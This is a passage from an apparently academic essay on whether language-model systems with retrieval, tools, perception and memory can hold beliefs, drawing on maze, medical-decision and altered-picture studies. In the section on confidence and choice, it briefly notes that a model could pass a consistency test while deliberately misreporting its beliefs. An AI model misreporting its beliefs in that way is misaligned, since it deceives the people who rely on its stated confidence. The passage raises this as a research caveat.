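Walters and colleagues looked for the conflict inside three open models. They used footballers who had recently changed clubs, and estimated from the activity at each layer how strongly the model favoured each club's name. When Alibaba's Qwen3 8B gave an outdated answer despite having the player's current Wikipedia page, the new club scored higher at first in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it just before the end. The page had therefore influenced the model even when it got the answer wrong. However, the prompt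 also listed the old club as something the model knew, so the test didn't purely compare evidence with memory. The researchers also didn't alter the activity to check that it caused the final answer.

### Being right because the source is right

Retrieval helps a system give true answers, and it can also make their truth depend less on luck, as knowledge requires. A model trained last year will name last year's chief executive whether or not she is still in the job. A system that reads a current page will change its answer when someone else takes the job.

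This works only if the answer comes from a current page. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had taken over in March. If Chriss had still been in the job, the same answer would have been true only by luck, like the right time on a stopped clock.

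Across the seven model configurations tested with a fixed set of search results, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Google's Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the relevant page in the search results, and none when the page was already in its prompt. A citation alone is weak evidence that an answer came from its source. When models gave outdated answers to open questions that asked for a source, 27 of their 33 citations were to pages that contradicted the answers.

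When retrieval does work, the answer is right largely because the source is right and the search program found it. The system could still count as knowing the answer, since people learn most of their geography by trusting books. But we would hesitate to say that someone knew which country was south of Rwanda if she would have repeated any country the book named. A system that repeats whatever it retrieves can still be reliable if its search program finds only good pages, but then much of the credit belongs to the search program and the people who wrote the pages.

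Retrieval does more to support the claim that a system knows something than the claim that it believes it, even though knowledge requires belief. Retrieval connects the system's answer to the facts in a way that a lucky guess is not, but an encyclopedia has that connection too, and it doesn't believe anything. Suppose a chatbot reads on a pharmacy's website that the pharmacy closes at six. If a user mentions at a quarter to six that she still has to collect her prescription, and the chatbot tells her to hurry, there is a stronger case that it believes what it read.

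## Adding tools and the power to act

Retrieval gives a system more to read, while tools let it take actions, such as running a program or sending an email, and then respond to the results. The ability to act ought to matter for belief, since most accounts define belief partly by what a believer does.

### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The surrounding program describes the available tools in the context and then repeats four steps:

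1. The model produces a tool call, which is text in an agreed format, such as the name of a program and the file to run it on.
2. Software outside the model recognises the call and carries it out.
3. The software adds the result to the context.
4. The model runs again on the longer context, so its next call can depend on the result.

The loop ends when the model produces a final reply instead of a tool call, or reaches a step limit. The model still only produces text, but some of that text changes files, and the changed files affect what the model receives next.

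Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why her calendar program shows Thursday's meetings on Wednesday. The agent searches the code and finds a part that converts times between time zones. It writes that this part probably moves meetings just after midnight to the previous day. It then tests two meetings, one at half past midnight and one at noon. If the conversion were the cause, only the early meeting would appear on the wrong day, but both do.

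The agent drops the time zone explanation and looks at how the program numbers the days. One file counts Monday as 0, which makes Thursday 3. Another counts Monday as 1, so it reads 3 as Wednesday. The second file has no day 0, so a Monday meeting should show no day. The agent tests one before changing anything, and no day appears. It then corrects the numbering and reruns all the tests, which pass.

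Text prediction may well explain the agent's first guess without beliefs, since programmers who write about wrong dates often go on to mention time zones. The agent's test of a noon meeting is harder to explain this way, because the user never mentioned noon and the test is useful only for finding out whether the time zone is to blame.

After the test, the context contains more text about time zones than before, yet the agent stops investigating them. We can predict this if we suppose that the agent believed the time zone was to blame and has now changed its mind. We can also predict that it would have kept investigating time zones if the noon meeting had appeared on the right day, and that it would have changed its plan in the same way if a colleague had reported the result in a message. In the Monday test, the agent then applies the new explanation to a case that nobody had complained about.

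A sceptic could reply that the network has learned from many records of programmers fixing bugs and is predicting how such a record would continue. That may be true, but to predict this record, the sceptic has to work out what a competent programmer would conclude from the noon test, which means attributing beliefs to an imaginary programmer. An interpretationist will see little reason not to attribute those beliefs to the agent. A representationalist will want to know whether the same internal state led to both the search for the numbering and the Monday test.

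### Is text enough to act with?

Stalnaker defines belief by how it disposes a system to act, so when a system can do very little, we have few chances to find out that we have attributed the wrong belief to it. This is why the objection that a language model only produces text is a problem for interpretationists.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the limitation is easy to remove, since engineers have already connected language models to robot arms. They also argue that text offers enough different actions by itself, and support this with a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues of models playing economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other, the responder, refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers if it had previously played the responder.

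That is how someone might behave after learning what it is like to receive a stingy offer. But a transcript that repeatedly discusses fair shares might also make a generous number more likely, so explaining the behavior by belief adds less here than it did with the calendar. Coding agents are better evidence. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, they break a large task into smaller ones, write and debug code across several files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. An interpretationist can naturally describe them as having beliefs about the code, a desire to satisfy the user and an intention to follow the current plan.

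### Whose goals?

Despite this, Goldstein and Levinstein think it remains an open question whether agents have the dispositions that belief requires. They worry most about the instability of models' behaviour. They also point out that an agent's goals come from the user's prompt. If "fix the calendar" already explains what the agent is trying to do, saying that it wants to fix the calendar may only repeat the instruction. They add that current agents start each session blank, and that an agent's behaviour comes from a mix of training and instructions with no clear order of priority.

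The objection about goals is stronger against desire than against belief. An accountant gets her goals from her employer, but she still has her own beliefs about where the missing money went. The user in the calendar example supplied the goal but didn't mention day numbering, so we can't predict from her prompt alone that the agent will test a Monday. However, interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, so if an agent had no desires, they would have nothing to combine its beliefs with.

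A maze experiment gives some idea of how far a prompt controls an agent's goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B move through a small maze towards a goal square. The model received the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, so it could pursue a means to the goal as well as the goal itself.

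The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. So the prompt doesn't fully determine what the agent pursues. This weakens the claim that the agent's goals merely repeat the instruction, but it supports the claim that they are a patchwork.

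### The agent's map

Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's moves with what it seemed to represent about the maze. They recorded its internal activity just before it began to reason about a move, and trained a probe on that activity to predict what each square contained. The probe was correct about 70% of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was much less reliable about walls.

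The researchers then had a decoded map for each move and calculated the best moves on it. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the agent's failures may come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of interest in the goal. We explain a person's mistake the same way when we say she turned left because she thought the station was there.

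This evidence is weaker than it looks for two reasons. Some moves that are bad in the real maze will look good on an inaccurate map by chance, especially in an open maze, where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. Also, about 87% of the model's moves were among the best in the real maze, so they fitted the maze better than they fitted the map that was supposed to explain them. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several possible positions, more moves fitted the maps than fitted the real maze, but each extra position also gives a move another way to count as correct.

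To find out whether the model used the map, the researchers copied in activity from mazes where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they edited every layer at once, and only at the maze text or just before the move. Editing a single layer at the places where the probe had read the map had no effect. In Othello-GPT, editing the represented board did change the predicted moves. So the maze study shows that the agent has information about its surroundings, but gives only weak evidence that this particular map guides its actions.

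### Walking into a wall

A follow-up, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), studied 3,194 decisions by the same model in a maze with a key and a door. In three cases it describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction but moved in that direction anyway. These look like clear failures of guidance, although the researchers asked for the reports in separate runs, so the model didn't have its report in its context when it moved.

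To measure such failures more generally, they used a probe to estimate how likely each position was according to the model, and inferred from the model's moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value that the agent gives up by making move $a$ instead of the best available move:

$$R=\max_{a'}E[V(a')]-E[V(a)],$$

where $E[V(a)]$ is the average value of the positions that the move might lead to, weighted by the probe's probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is at square A and 20% that it is at B. Moving up is worth 2 from A and nothing from B, which averages 1.6. Moving left is worth 1 from A and 1.5 from B, which averages 1.1. An agent that moves left has a gap of 0.5.

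The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the probe's estimate of the agent's position became less precise, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a more precise representation of the maze. It may partly come from the measurement, because the researchers inferred the values separately before and after reasoning, and those values predicted only 29.2% and 45.2% of unseen moves, respectively. Guessing among the four possible moves would get 25%.

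The researchers also asked the model about its surroundings at points during its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a switch between right and wrong in at least one of its six answers about the current situation. This isn't much evidence against belief. A chess player can change her mind about a move several times while remaining certain where all the pieces are, because what she is revising is her opinion about what the move would lead to.

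Changing the model's written reasoning was the most direct way to change its choice. When Okcu and colleagues combined the maze from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, the model gave the other decision's move a probability of about 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made in that maze only 13% to 17%. Adding a single sentence saying that its second choice was correct usually made it switch, although this worked less often when it already strongly favoured a move. Pushing its internal activity towards a particular move succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, no better than a random push.

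If this agent has beliefs that guide its actions, they seem to depend heavily on text the instance has already written. A person who works from her own notes could be misled in a similar way if a stranger swapped them. But she would probably notice that the new notes described a different position, whereas the model often continued as if the replacement text were its own.

Mismatches between what agents say and do can also come from how researchers read the text. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that two models seemed to act against their stated decision in 26.4% and 22.0% of cases when a program extracted the decision from ordinary prose. The program often picked out an option that the model had mentioned and rejected. When the models had to label their decision explicitly, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

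### Confidence and choice

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates of models' confidence from static settings, such as quizzes, with the models' behavior in interactive ones, and concluded that the two don't align. One test was whether models bet in the direction their stated probabilities suggest. But a mismatch shows a lack of belief only if we know how a believer would have acted, and that depends on what the believer wants.

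In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the connection without assuming anything about the model's preferences. They gave four models medical cases and asked, in separate conversations, how likely a condition was and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model uses, the decision shouldn't help us predict who has the condition once we know that probability.

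Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, and diagnoses 40 of them with the illness. Thirty patients turn out to be ill, 20 from the 40 it diagnosed and 10 from the other 60. The model's diagnoses must then reflect information that its stated 30% left out.

All four models failed this test in all four medical areas. But for the strongest models, adding the decision reduced the error in predicting who was ill by only about 5% on average, compared with 15% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The test is also so strict that a model would fail if it rounded 28% and 33% to 30% but diagnosed the second group more often. The models' choices usually moved in a consistent direction as their stated probabilities rose. So a stated probability is a fair but incomplete guide to what a strong model will decide, at least for single decisions without tools. Yamin and colleagues add that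 a model could pass the test while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

Other studies look at when models decline to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the less confident Google's Gemma 27B was about a question, the more likely it was to decline it later. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models which described their uncertainty accurately didn't become more cautious when mistakes carried severe penalties. These models may have failed to act on a belief, or they may not have had the goal of avoiding the penalties. The second possibility would bring back the doubt about whether an agent has the goals in its prompt.

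A model's stated confidence and its actions may match closely without either reflecting a belief about how likely the model is to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Gemma 3's stated confidence on a set of factual questions was a much better predictor of whether it would decline to answer than of whether its answer was correct. The scores were 0.79 for declining and 0.56 for correctness, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a model says that it is sure, it may therefore be reporting that it is committed to answering.

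### Do tools leave the model's faults in place?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that we shouldn't treat language-model agents as normal agents, because tools and other additions can mitigate the faults of the underlying model but not remove them. They name four faults: the model keeps no record from one run to the next, its output is partly random, small changes in wording can change its behaviour a great deal, and everything reaches it as tokens. They accept that tool calls are more predictable because they have to follow a fixed format, and that developers can log them. But the model still produces the calls, so a misleading prompt can lead it to misuse a tool, and the same instruction may produce a different action next time.

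Their main concern is whether we can identify the same agent over time, but their argument also casts doubt on guidance and persistence. The 2026 maze studies support part of the argument. A single sentence could reverse the model's choice, and a useless key could lead it off course. But Arghal and colleagues also rotated or reflected the mazes, or swapped the start and the goal, which changed the text a great deal without making the task harder. They found no significant difference in how well the model did. So the model was sensitive to suggestive text but not to every change in the text.

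Perrier and Bennett also say that a single contradictory token can unravel an entire plan. That underrates the loop, because a coding agent that makes a bad guess can run a test and discard the guess, as in the calendar example. If every slip ruined the plan, it would be hard to explain what agents could do by 2026. But the loop corrects only mistakes that produce a noticeable result. A test can't help an agent that never runs it, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that several leading models became more overconfident about succeeding as they worked through long tasks. Perrier and Bennett are therefore right that tools don't fix the model's own faults. The whole system needn't have those faults to the same degree, though, just as a forgetful person can keep her appointments by checking her diary.

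### Asking and being asked

Tools affect inquiry more than they affect any other check. A plain dialogue system can only ask its user to look, and a system with automatic retrieval receives whatever passages the search program selects. An agent can choose what to find out, act to find it out, and use the result. If someone asks whether a pharmacy is open, the agent can look up the opening hours, notice that they are for another branch, and search again.

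The fact that an agent investigates only when a user gives it a task doesn't show that it has no beliefs. A plumber inspects boilers only when customers call, and we still think she has beliefs about them. Whether an inquiry is the agent's own depends on who decides what to inspect. If a user says "run the tests" and the agent reports the result, the inquiry is mostly the user's. But an agent told to "fix the calendar" might test a noon meeting because the result would show which explanation is right. That agent has chosen the question, so its test should count as inquiry. Researchers could check for this by giving agents a tool with a penalty for each use, and seeing whether they use it more when they are less sure and when a mistake would matter more.

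Inquiry on request is still narrower than human inquiry. A person cooking may notice a pot boiling over even though nobody asked her to watch it. An agent that runs only when a user sends a message can't notice anything between messages. It can pass the inquiry check for a claim about the code it is working on, but not for a claim about something that changes while it isn't running.

Tools also help with revision, because a failed test gives the system evidence that doesn't depend on a user's opinion. They help settle a state's content, or what it is about, as Dennett's additions did for the thermostat. If a state leads an agent to search, test and repair one particular program, it is hard to interpret that state as being about anything else. For guidance, tools mainly give us more behavior to observe. When an agent says there is a wall to the left, we can see whether it still turns left,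 whereas a chatbot can do nothing with that information beyond stating it.

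## Adding perception and a body

A coding agent that tests a calendar program receives the result as text, like all its other input. Some critics think this limits the agent more than any lack of tools does, because a system that has only dealt with words has nothing to connect them to. The philosophers who first discussed adding a camera disagreed about whether it would help.

### Words explained by more words

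In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese dictionary. She could look up a word, then the words in its definition, and so on forever, without learning what any of them stands for. Harnad asks how symbols could have a meaning within the system itself, instead of one that depends on the meanings in our heads. He answers that the system has to connect some basic words to an ability to recognise things. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn from a sentence that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and use that description to pick one out.

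Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a similar point about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable while a very intelligent octopus listens in. The octopus has never seen either island, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to pass for one of the islanders in small talk. Then one islander invents a catapult and tells the other about it. Bender and Koller think the octopus could not make sense of this message, because it has never connected the words to anything on land.

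Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong view about what the octopus can represent, but they don't think the objection rules out representation in language models. They point out that cats do affect a model's states, though indirectly, because cats cause people to write about them and that writing shapes the model. They also doubt that a state must be caused by the thing it represents. A barometer reading represents a coming storm, but it is caused by a drop in air pressure, which also causes the storm, and not by the storm itself.

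They add that a capable octopus could form hypotheses about whatever produces the messages, much as scientists infer things too small to see. In a 2024 experiment they cite, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences generated by hidden processes. The networks developed internal states whose arrangement matched what an ideal reasoner would believe about those processes. This shows that a network can learn about something it never observes directly, although the processes were far simpler than an island.

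The reply that appeals to long causal chains works well for Rwanda, because Rwanda has caused people to write a great deal about it. It doesn't help with the pot across the room, because no causal chain leads from the water in that pot to the model's weights. The system needs a sense organ to get information about the water, unless someone reports on it.

Searle considered this possibility in 1980 as the "robot reply" to his Chinese Room argument. Its proponents claim that a robot with the computer inside it, a television camera to see with, and arms and legs to act with would really understand, unlike the computer alone. Searle answered that anyone who argues this has already conceded his main point, that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He then imagined himself in a room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those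 he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. He is still only matching symbols, so he understands no more than before.

His answer shows that the man in the room learns nothing from the camera. Whether the robot learns anything is the same dispute as the one over the systems reply. But even if the camera adds no understanding, it makes a difference to the content of the robot's internal states. Some of them can now depend on whether the pot is full of water or empty, which none could without the camera, just as the enriched thermostat's states came to depend on one particular room.

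### How a picture enters a language model

A digital picture is a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. In a common design, the image encoder cuts the grid into small squares. If the squares are 16 pixels wide, a picture of 480 by 480 pixels gives

$$\frac{480}{16}\times\frac{480}{16}=900$$

of them. The encoder turns each square into a list of numbers and uses attention to let the squares influence one another, so that a patch of brown can register as part of a leg. A further step converts the results into lists of the same length as the ones the language model uses for its tokens. The program puts these into the context alongside the user's question. When the model produces its answer, its attention layers can draw on a part of the picture in the same way as on an earlier word.

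*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of training a vision language model. In late fusion, developers train the language model on text alone and then connect it to an image encoder. In early fusion, they train it on a mixture of text and images. The language model can be much larger than the encoder. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder with 532 million weights joined to a language model with 20 billion active weights, nearly forty times as many.

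When a person sees a dog, the brain receives only signals from the eye. Searle could object that the model still receives only numbers, but a similar objection would apply to the brain. The important questions are how the signals depend on the dog and what the system does with them.

### The dog and the kennel

Shanahan thought that the words produced by the vision-language models of his day depended on images in the wrong way. He described most of these models as frozen models of which words and images occur together. The relation between a user's picture and the model's words is therefore "mere correlation", while the relation between the world people share and their words about it is causal. For example, if dogs in the training pictures often sat beside kennels, a model that correctly reports a dog in a user's picture may be responding to a kennel rather than the dog. It may also report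 a dog when it sees an empty kennel.

The contrast between correlation and causation is too sharp. When someone photographs a dog, the dog affects the light that reaches the camera, the light determines the pixels, and the pixels affect the model's answer, so every step is causal. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a photograph of an identical twin, which shows only one twin, even though it looks just like both, because only that twin stood in front of the camera. Pictures give a language model this kind of connection to particular things, which a general description can't.

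The kennel example still raises a problem, because the picture can cause the answer without the dog playing any part. The same problem arises with the frog whose brain state might mean "fly or bee". People have it too, since someone glancing at a shape beside a kennel at dusk may see a dog that isn't there. Correlations in training data don't tell us how serious the problem is for a given model. Shanahan says the answer depends on how the particular system works. Researchers can test this by changing only the dog in the picture and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

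### Dogs with five legs

Vo and colleagues did something very close to this. They changed one detail in pictures of familiar things, such as animals, car and shoe logos, flags and chessboards. For example, they gave a puma a fifth leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They then asked five models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, neutral questions like "How many legs does this animal have?"

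All five models correctly answered every question about a small set of unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures and related puzzles, such as modified optical illusions, their accuracy averaged 17.05%. About 75.70% of the time, they gave the answer the researchers had predicted from familiarity or the surrounding pattern. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%. People working under time pressure scored between about 45% and 96%.

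The models seem to miscount legs even though they have the visual information they need. Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the activity of image encoders, and it recovered the information needed for leg counting with 95.26% accuracy. When they removed the background from the pictures, the models' average score rose to 38.14%. So something about recognising the scene led the models to answer without using the information, in effect describing pumas in general rather than the puma in the picture. The failure lies as much in how the information guides the answer as in perception.

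Models have improved since then, but it is hard to tell by how much. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* reports scores on Vo and colleagues' test for several 2026 models: 80.6 for ByteDance's own Seed2.0 Lite, 73.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42.8 for GPT-5.4. ByteDance sells one of these models and doesn't explain how it ran the test, so its figures may not be comparable with the original 17%. The test's pictures and answers have also been public since 2025, so developers could have trained on them or on similar pictures.

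New pictures are better for this purpose. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears, and tested 16 models on them. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. People who saw each picture for a few seconds scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did best on the ordinary pictures, with 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual number 77% of the time, and did so much more often when a part was missing than when one had been added.

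Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these tests. Switching it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 percentage points, but the researchers didn't try this with Sonnet 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The results therefore don't show how a leading model would do with this reasoning switched on.

A defender of the models could say that "four" is a reasonable answer. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) points out that the expectation that misleads a model about an altered picture helps it with an ordinary one, so weakening the expectation could cause new mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and that a model's visual count is right 95% of the time. If the model counts five, Bayes's rule gives odds on five legs of

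$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 0.0019,$$

or about 0.2%. The model should conclude that it has miscounted.

*CounterCount* provides a rough test of this defence. In one version, Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. If the warning led a model to expect one altered picture in ten, the same count would give odds of 19 to 9 on five legs, or about 68%, and the model should change its answer. But average accuracy rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%. The models may have counted less accurately than the example assumes, but reasonable distrust of their own perception seems to explain only a small part of the failure.

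A better explanation is that the models attend too little to the relevant parts of the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models attended less to these parts when they gave the usual number, and that artificially increasing this attention reduced the error. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted also helped slightly. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models were responding to what they recognised in the picture and not just to a familiar word in the question.

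If the problem is a hasty look, a second look should help. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, gave models enlarged or cropped views of the altered part without saying what was unusual about it. These views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but several open models did about the same or worse. The test was unusually hard because the prompts also reminded the models of what is normally true.

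Models that can inspect a picture more closely often don't. Vo and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming, but it used them on only 29.66% of the questions, and its score rose by less than two percentage points. A person who believed that pumas have four legs and noticed something odd about the one in the picture would look again. To pass the inquiry check, a system has to not only have such tools but use them when its first impression is doubtful.

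These results support Shanahan's worry about the kennel, but they don't show that it is a barrier in principle. The models answered correctly on about half of the altered pictures in *CounterCount*, where the usual number would have been wrong. *CDH-Bench* (2026), another test with matched pictures, concludes that models are often more reliable about what is usual than about what is in front of them. We should be most careful about saying that a system believes what it sees when the picture shows what the system would have guessed anyway. A full pot is an easier case than a five-legged dog, because most pots could as easily be empty.

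### Concepts with and without pictures

Pictures might also change what words mean to a model even when there is no picture in the context. Qihui Xu and colleagues investigated this in *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They had language models rate about 4,400 words that thousands of people had rated in earlier studies. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how emotionally arousing a word is. Others concerned how much people experience what the word refers to by sight, touch or smell, or which parts of the body they use to act on it.

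The models' ratings were closest to people's on the first kind of question, less close on the senses, and least close on bodily action. Models that had also learned from images matched people better on questions related to vision. We would expect this if models learn something from pictures that text leaves out. But these models also differed from the text-only ones in other ways, so the pictures may not account for the whole improvement.

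Text conveys more about perception than one might expect. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research on models trained only on text, which found that the relations among the models' representations of colour words partly matched how similar the colours look to people. A model can learn from text, for example, that orange is closer to red than to blue.

None of this shows that a model without images lacks beliefs about visible things. A woman blind from birth may think of tomatoes differently from someone who has seen them, but she still believes that ripe ones are red. The ratings measure how closely a model's concepts resemble most people's, and a believer's concepts needn't resemble them in every respect. But blind people have other senses, so their example doesn't show whether a system with no senses could believe anything.

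### From SayCan to robots that see

SayCan, a 2022 system that Shanahan discusses, used a language model to control a robot that did simple household tasks. If a user asked it to clean up a spill, the model scored how useful each possible action would be, based on a short description such as "find a sponge". A separate program used the robot's sensors to score how feasible each action was at that moment. The system multiplied the two scores and chose the action with the highest result.

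Suppose, with invented figures, that the model scores "find a sponge" at 0.6 and "find a paper towel" at 0.3. No sponge is in sight, so the sensors give these actions feasibility scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the two scores for each action gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes for the paper towel. The language model never receives any information about the missing sponge. If anything believes the sponge is missing, it must be the whole system. Even that system has no general way to record what it detects, because its sensors only affect the feasibility scores of the actions on its list.

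Shanahan allows that the descriptions in SayCan might get some meaning from their position between perception and action. But he points out that the robot's language model learned from text alone, not by talking to people while doing things with them. If the robot says "I can get you a cup" and then brings one, a user might say it knew that a cup was within reach. Shanahan thinks a wise engineer might hesitate to say that it really understood the situation, especially if the robot could do only a few simple things in a carefully controlled room.

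The second half of that objection applies less to later robots. Google's PaLM-E (2023) fed camera images into the language model itself, so that one network could use both the request and the scene. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how it could pick out a bag of crisps from other objects on a counter when asked. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines two models. One processes the camera images, plans the task in words, searches the web if it needs to, and checks whether each step has succeeded. The other turns the instructions and images into movements. This robot can therefore check whether an action has worked, as well as whether it is possible. If it drops a cup while trying to put it in a cupboard, it may be able to detect that the cup is on the floor and change its plan. Its internal states therefore have a larger role in guiding its actions than SayCan's had, although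 this account of its abilities comes from the company that built it.

Google DeepMind designed a set of questions, ERQA, to test how well models reason about the scenes a robot might face. In ByteDance Seed's table, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.8 on ERQA and GPT-5.4 scored 64.5. But models answer these questions from pictures that someone else has chosen, so a high score doesn't show that a robot using the model would notice when it needed to look somewhere else. o4-mini had trouble noticing this with altered pictures.

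### Three answers about the pot

A text system can only ask its user to look into the pot and rely on her report. Cappelen and Dever may consider that enough contact, but the system cannot find out whether she looked into the wrong pot.

An image system can do more if she sends a photograph. It may recognize that she has photographed the kettle instead, or that the lid is on, and ask for another picture. If the photograph shows water near the rim, the system's answer can depend on the water without depending on her opinion of it. We could then attribute to the system the belief that the pot was full when she took the picture. The photograph won't change if she empties the pot afterwards, so if she asks again an hour later, the system should say that the pot "was" full.

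A robot could go to the pot, look inside and report back, as a person would in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. Researchers could turn this into an experiment by filling or emptying the pot at random while the robot is in another room, then asking it to make tea without mentioning the water. A robot that believes the pot is empty should take it to the tap, and one that believes it is full should put it on the stove. To rule out a lucky guess, they could use a pot that had been full on every previous day and empty it just before the robot arrived. The results from altered pictures suggest that some robots might glance at the familiar pot and put it on the stove empty.

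A robot that passed this test would have a strong claim to a belief about the water on most accounts. An interpretationist could predict what it did in each case, and a representationalist could look for a state that changed with the water and led the robot to the tap or the stove. Searle would still have doubts, as would anyone who thinks that full belief requires feelings.

### Believing what nobody can see from here

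It is harder to say whether the camera also affects the case that the robot believes Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan requires in general that a believer can update on evidence from the shared world. By that standard, the case for a belief about Burundi is stronger for a robot that can look into pots than for a text system with the same weights.

But if someone unplugs the robot's camera, its answers about Burundi and the internal states that produce them stay the same, and it can still use those answers to plan a journey. It would be strange if unplugging the camera ended its belief, since a person who shuts her eyes doesn't lose her beliefs about Africa. Shanahan could reply that she can open them again, and that he is describing when the word "belief" is appropriate, not a property that switches on and off. That is a fair account of why we are more comfortable using the word for the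 robot, but it doesn't give us a reason to think that the text system takes nothing about Burundi to be true.

Being able to see wouldn't help much with beliefs about Burundi anyway. Few people have seen the border, and someone standing at it would still need a map or a compass to know which country was to the south. Nearly everyone relies, as a language model does, on what surveyors and mapmakers have reported. So a belief can be about Burundi only if someone has perceived something, but that person needn't be the one who holds the belief.

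The pot is different because what is true of it can change within minutes. A system can take a user's word for what is in the pot, so even here belief doesn't strictly require perception. But without perception or a report, the system has only a guess about pots in general, which isn't a belief about what is in this one.

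## Adding memory

A robot that looked into the pot this morning needs a record of what it saw to report this afternoon that the pot was full. Within one conversation, the transcript is that record. Memory lets a record outlast the conversation. This matters for persistence because most of what people believe about their friends lasts longer than a single chat.

A record can last in three places. The running context holds the current conversation. Notes are text that a program keeps outside the model and copies into later contexts. The weights hold the results of training, and every conversation with the model uses the same weights. Suppose Alice once told her chatbot that she lives in Leeds and now says she has moved to York. The effect of this correction depends on which of the three places it reaches.

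### What ChatGPT keeps

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings. One covers details a user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, such as her name or what she can't eat. The other lets ChatGPT draw on past chats, so someone who once said she liked Thai food may get a Thai suggestion when she asks about lunch.

At first, ChatGPT saved memories only during a conversation, and usually needed a strong cue, such as being told to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI admits that these notes tend to go out of date, as the Singapore note would by August. In April 2025 it added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that curates memories from a user's chat history. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures, which show factual recall rising from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8%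 in 2026, and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%.

The same fact can be stored in several places. OpenAI's help pages list the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps, and advise users who want to erase a fact to remove it from all of them. If Alice deletes the chat in which she mentioned Leeds, a note made from that chat may survive, much as people keep beliefs after forgetting where they got them. A chatbot with only the note can't check whether Alice said that she lived in Leeds or that she was thinking of moving there.

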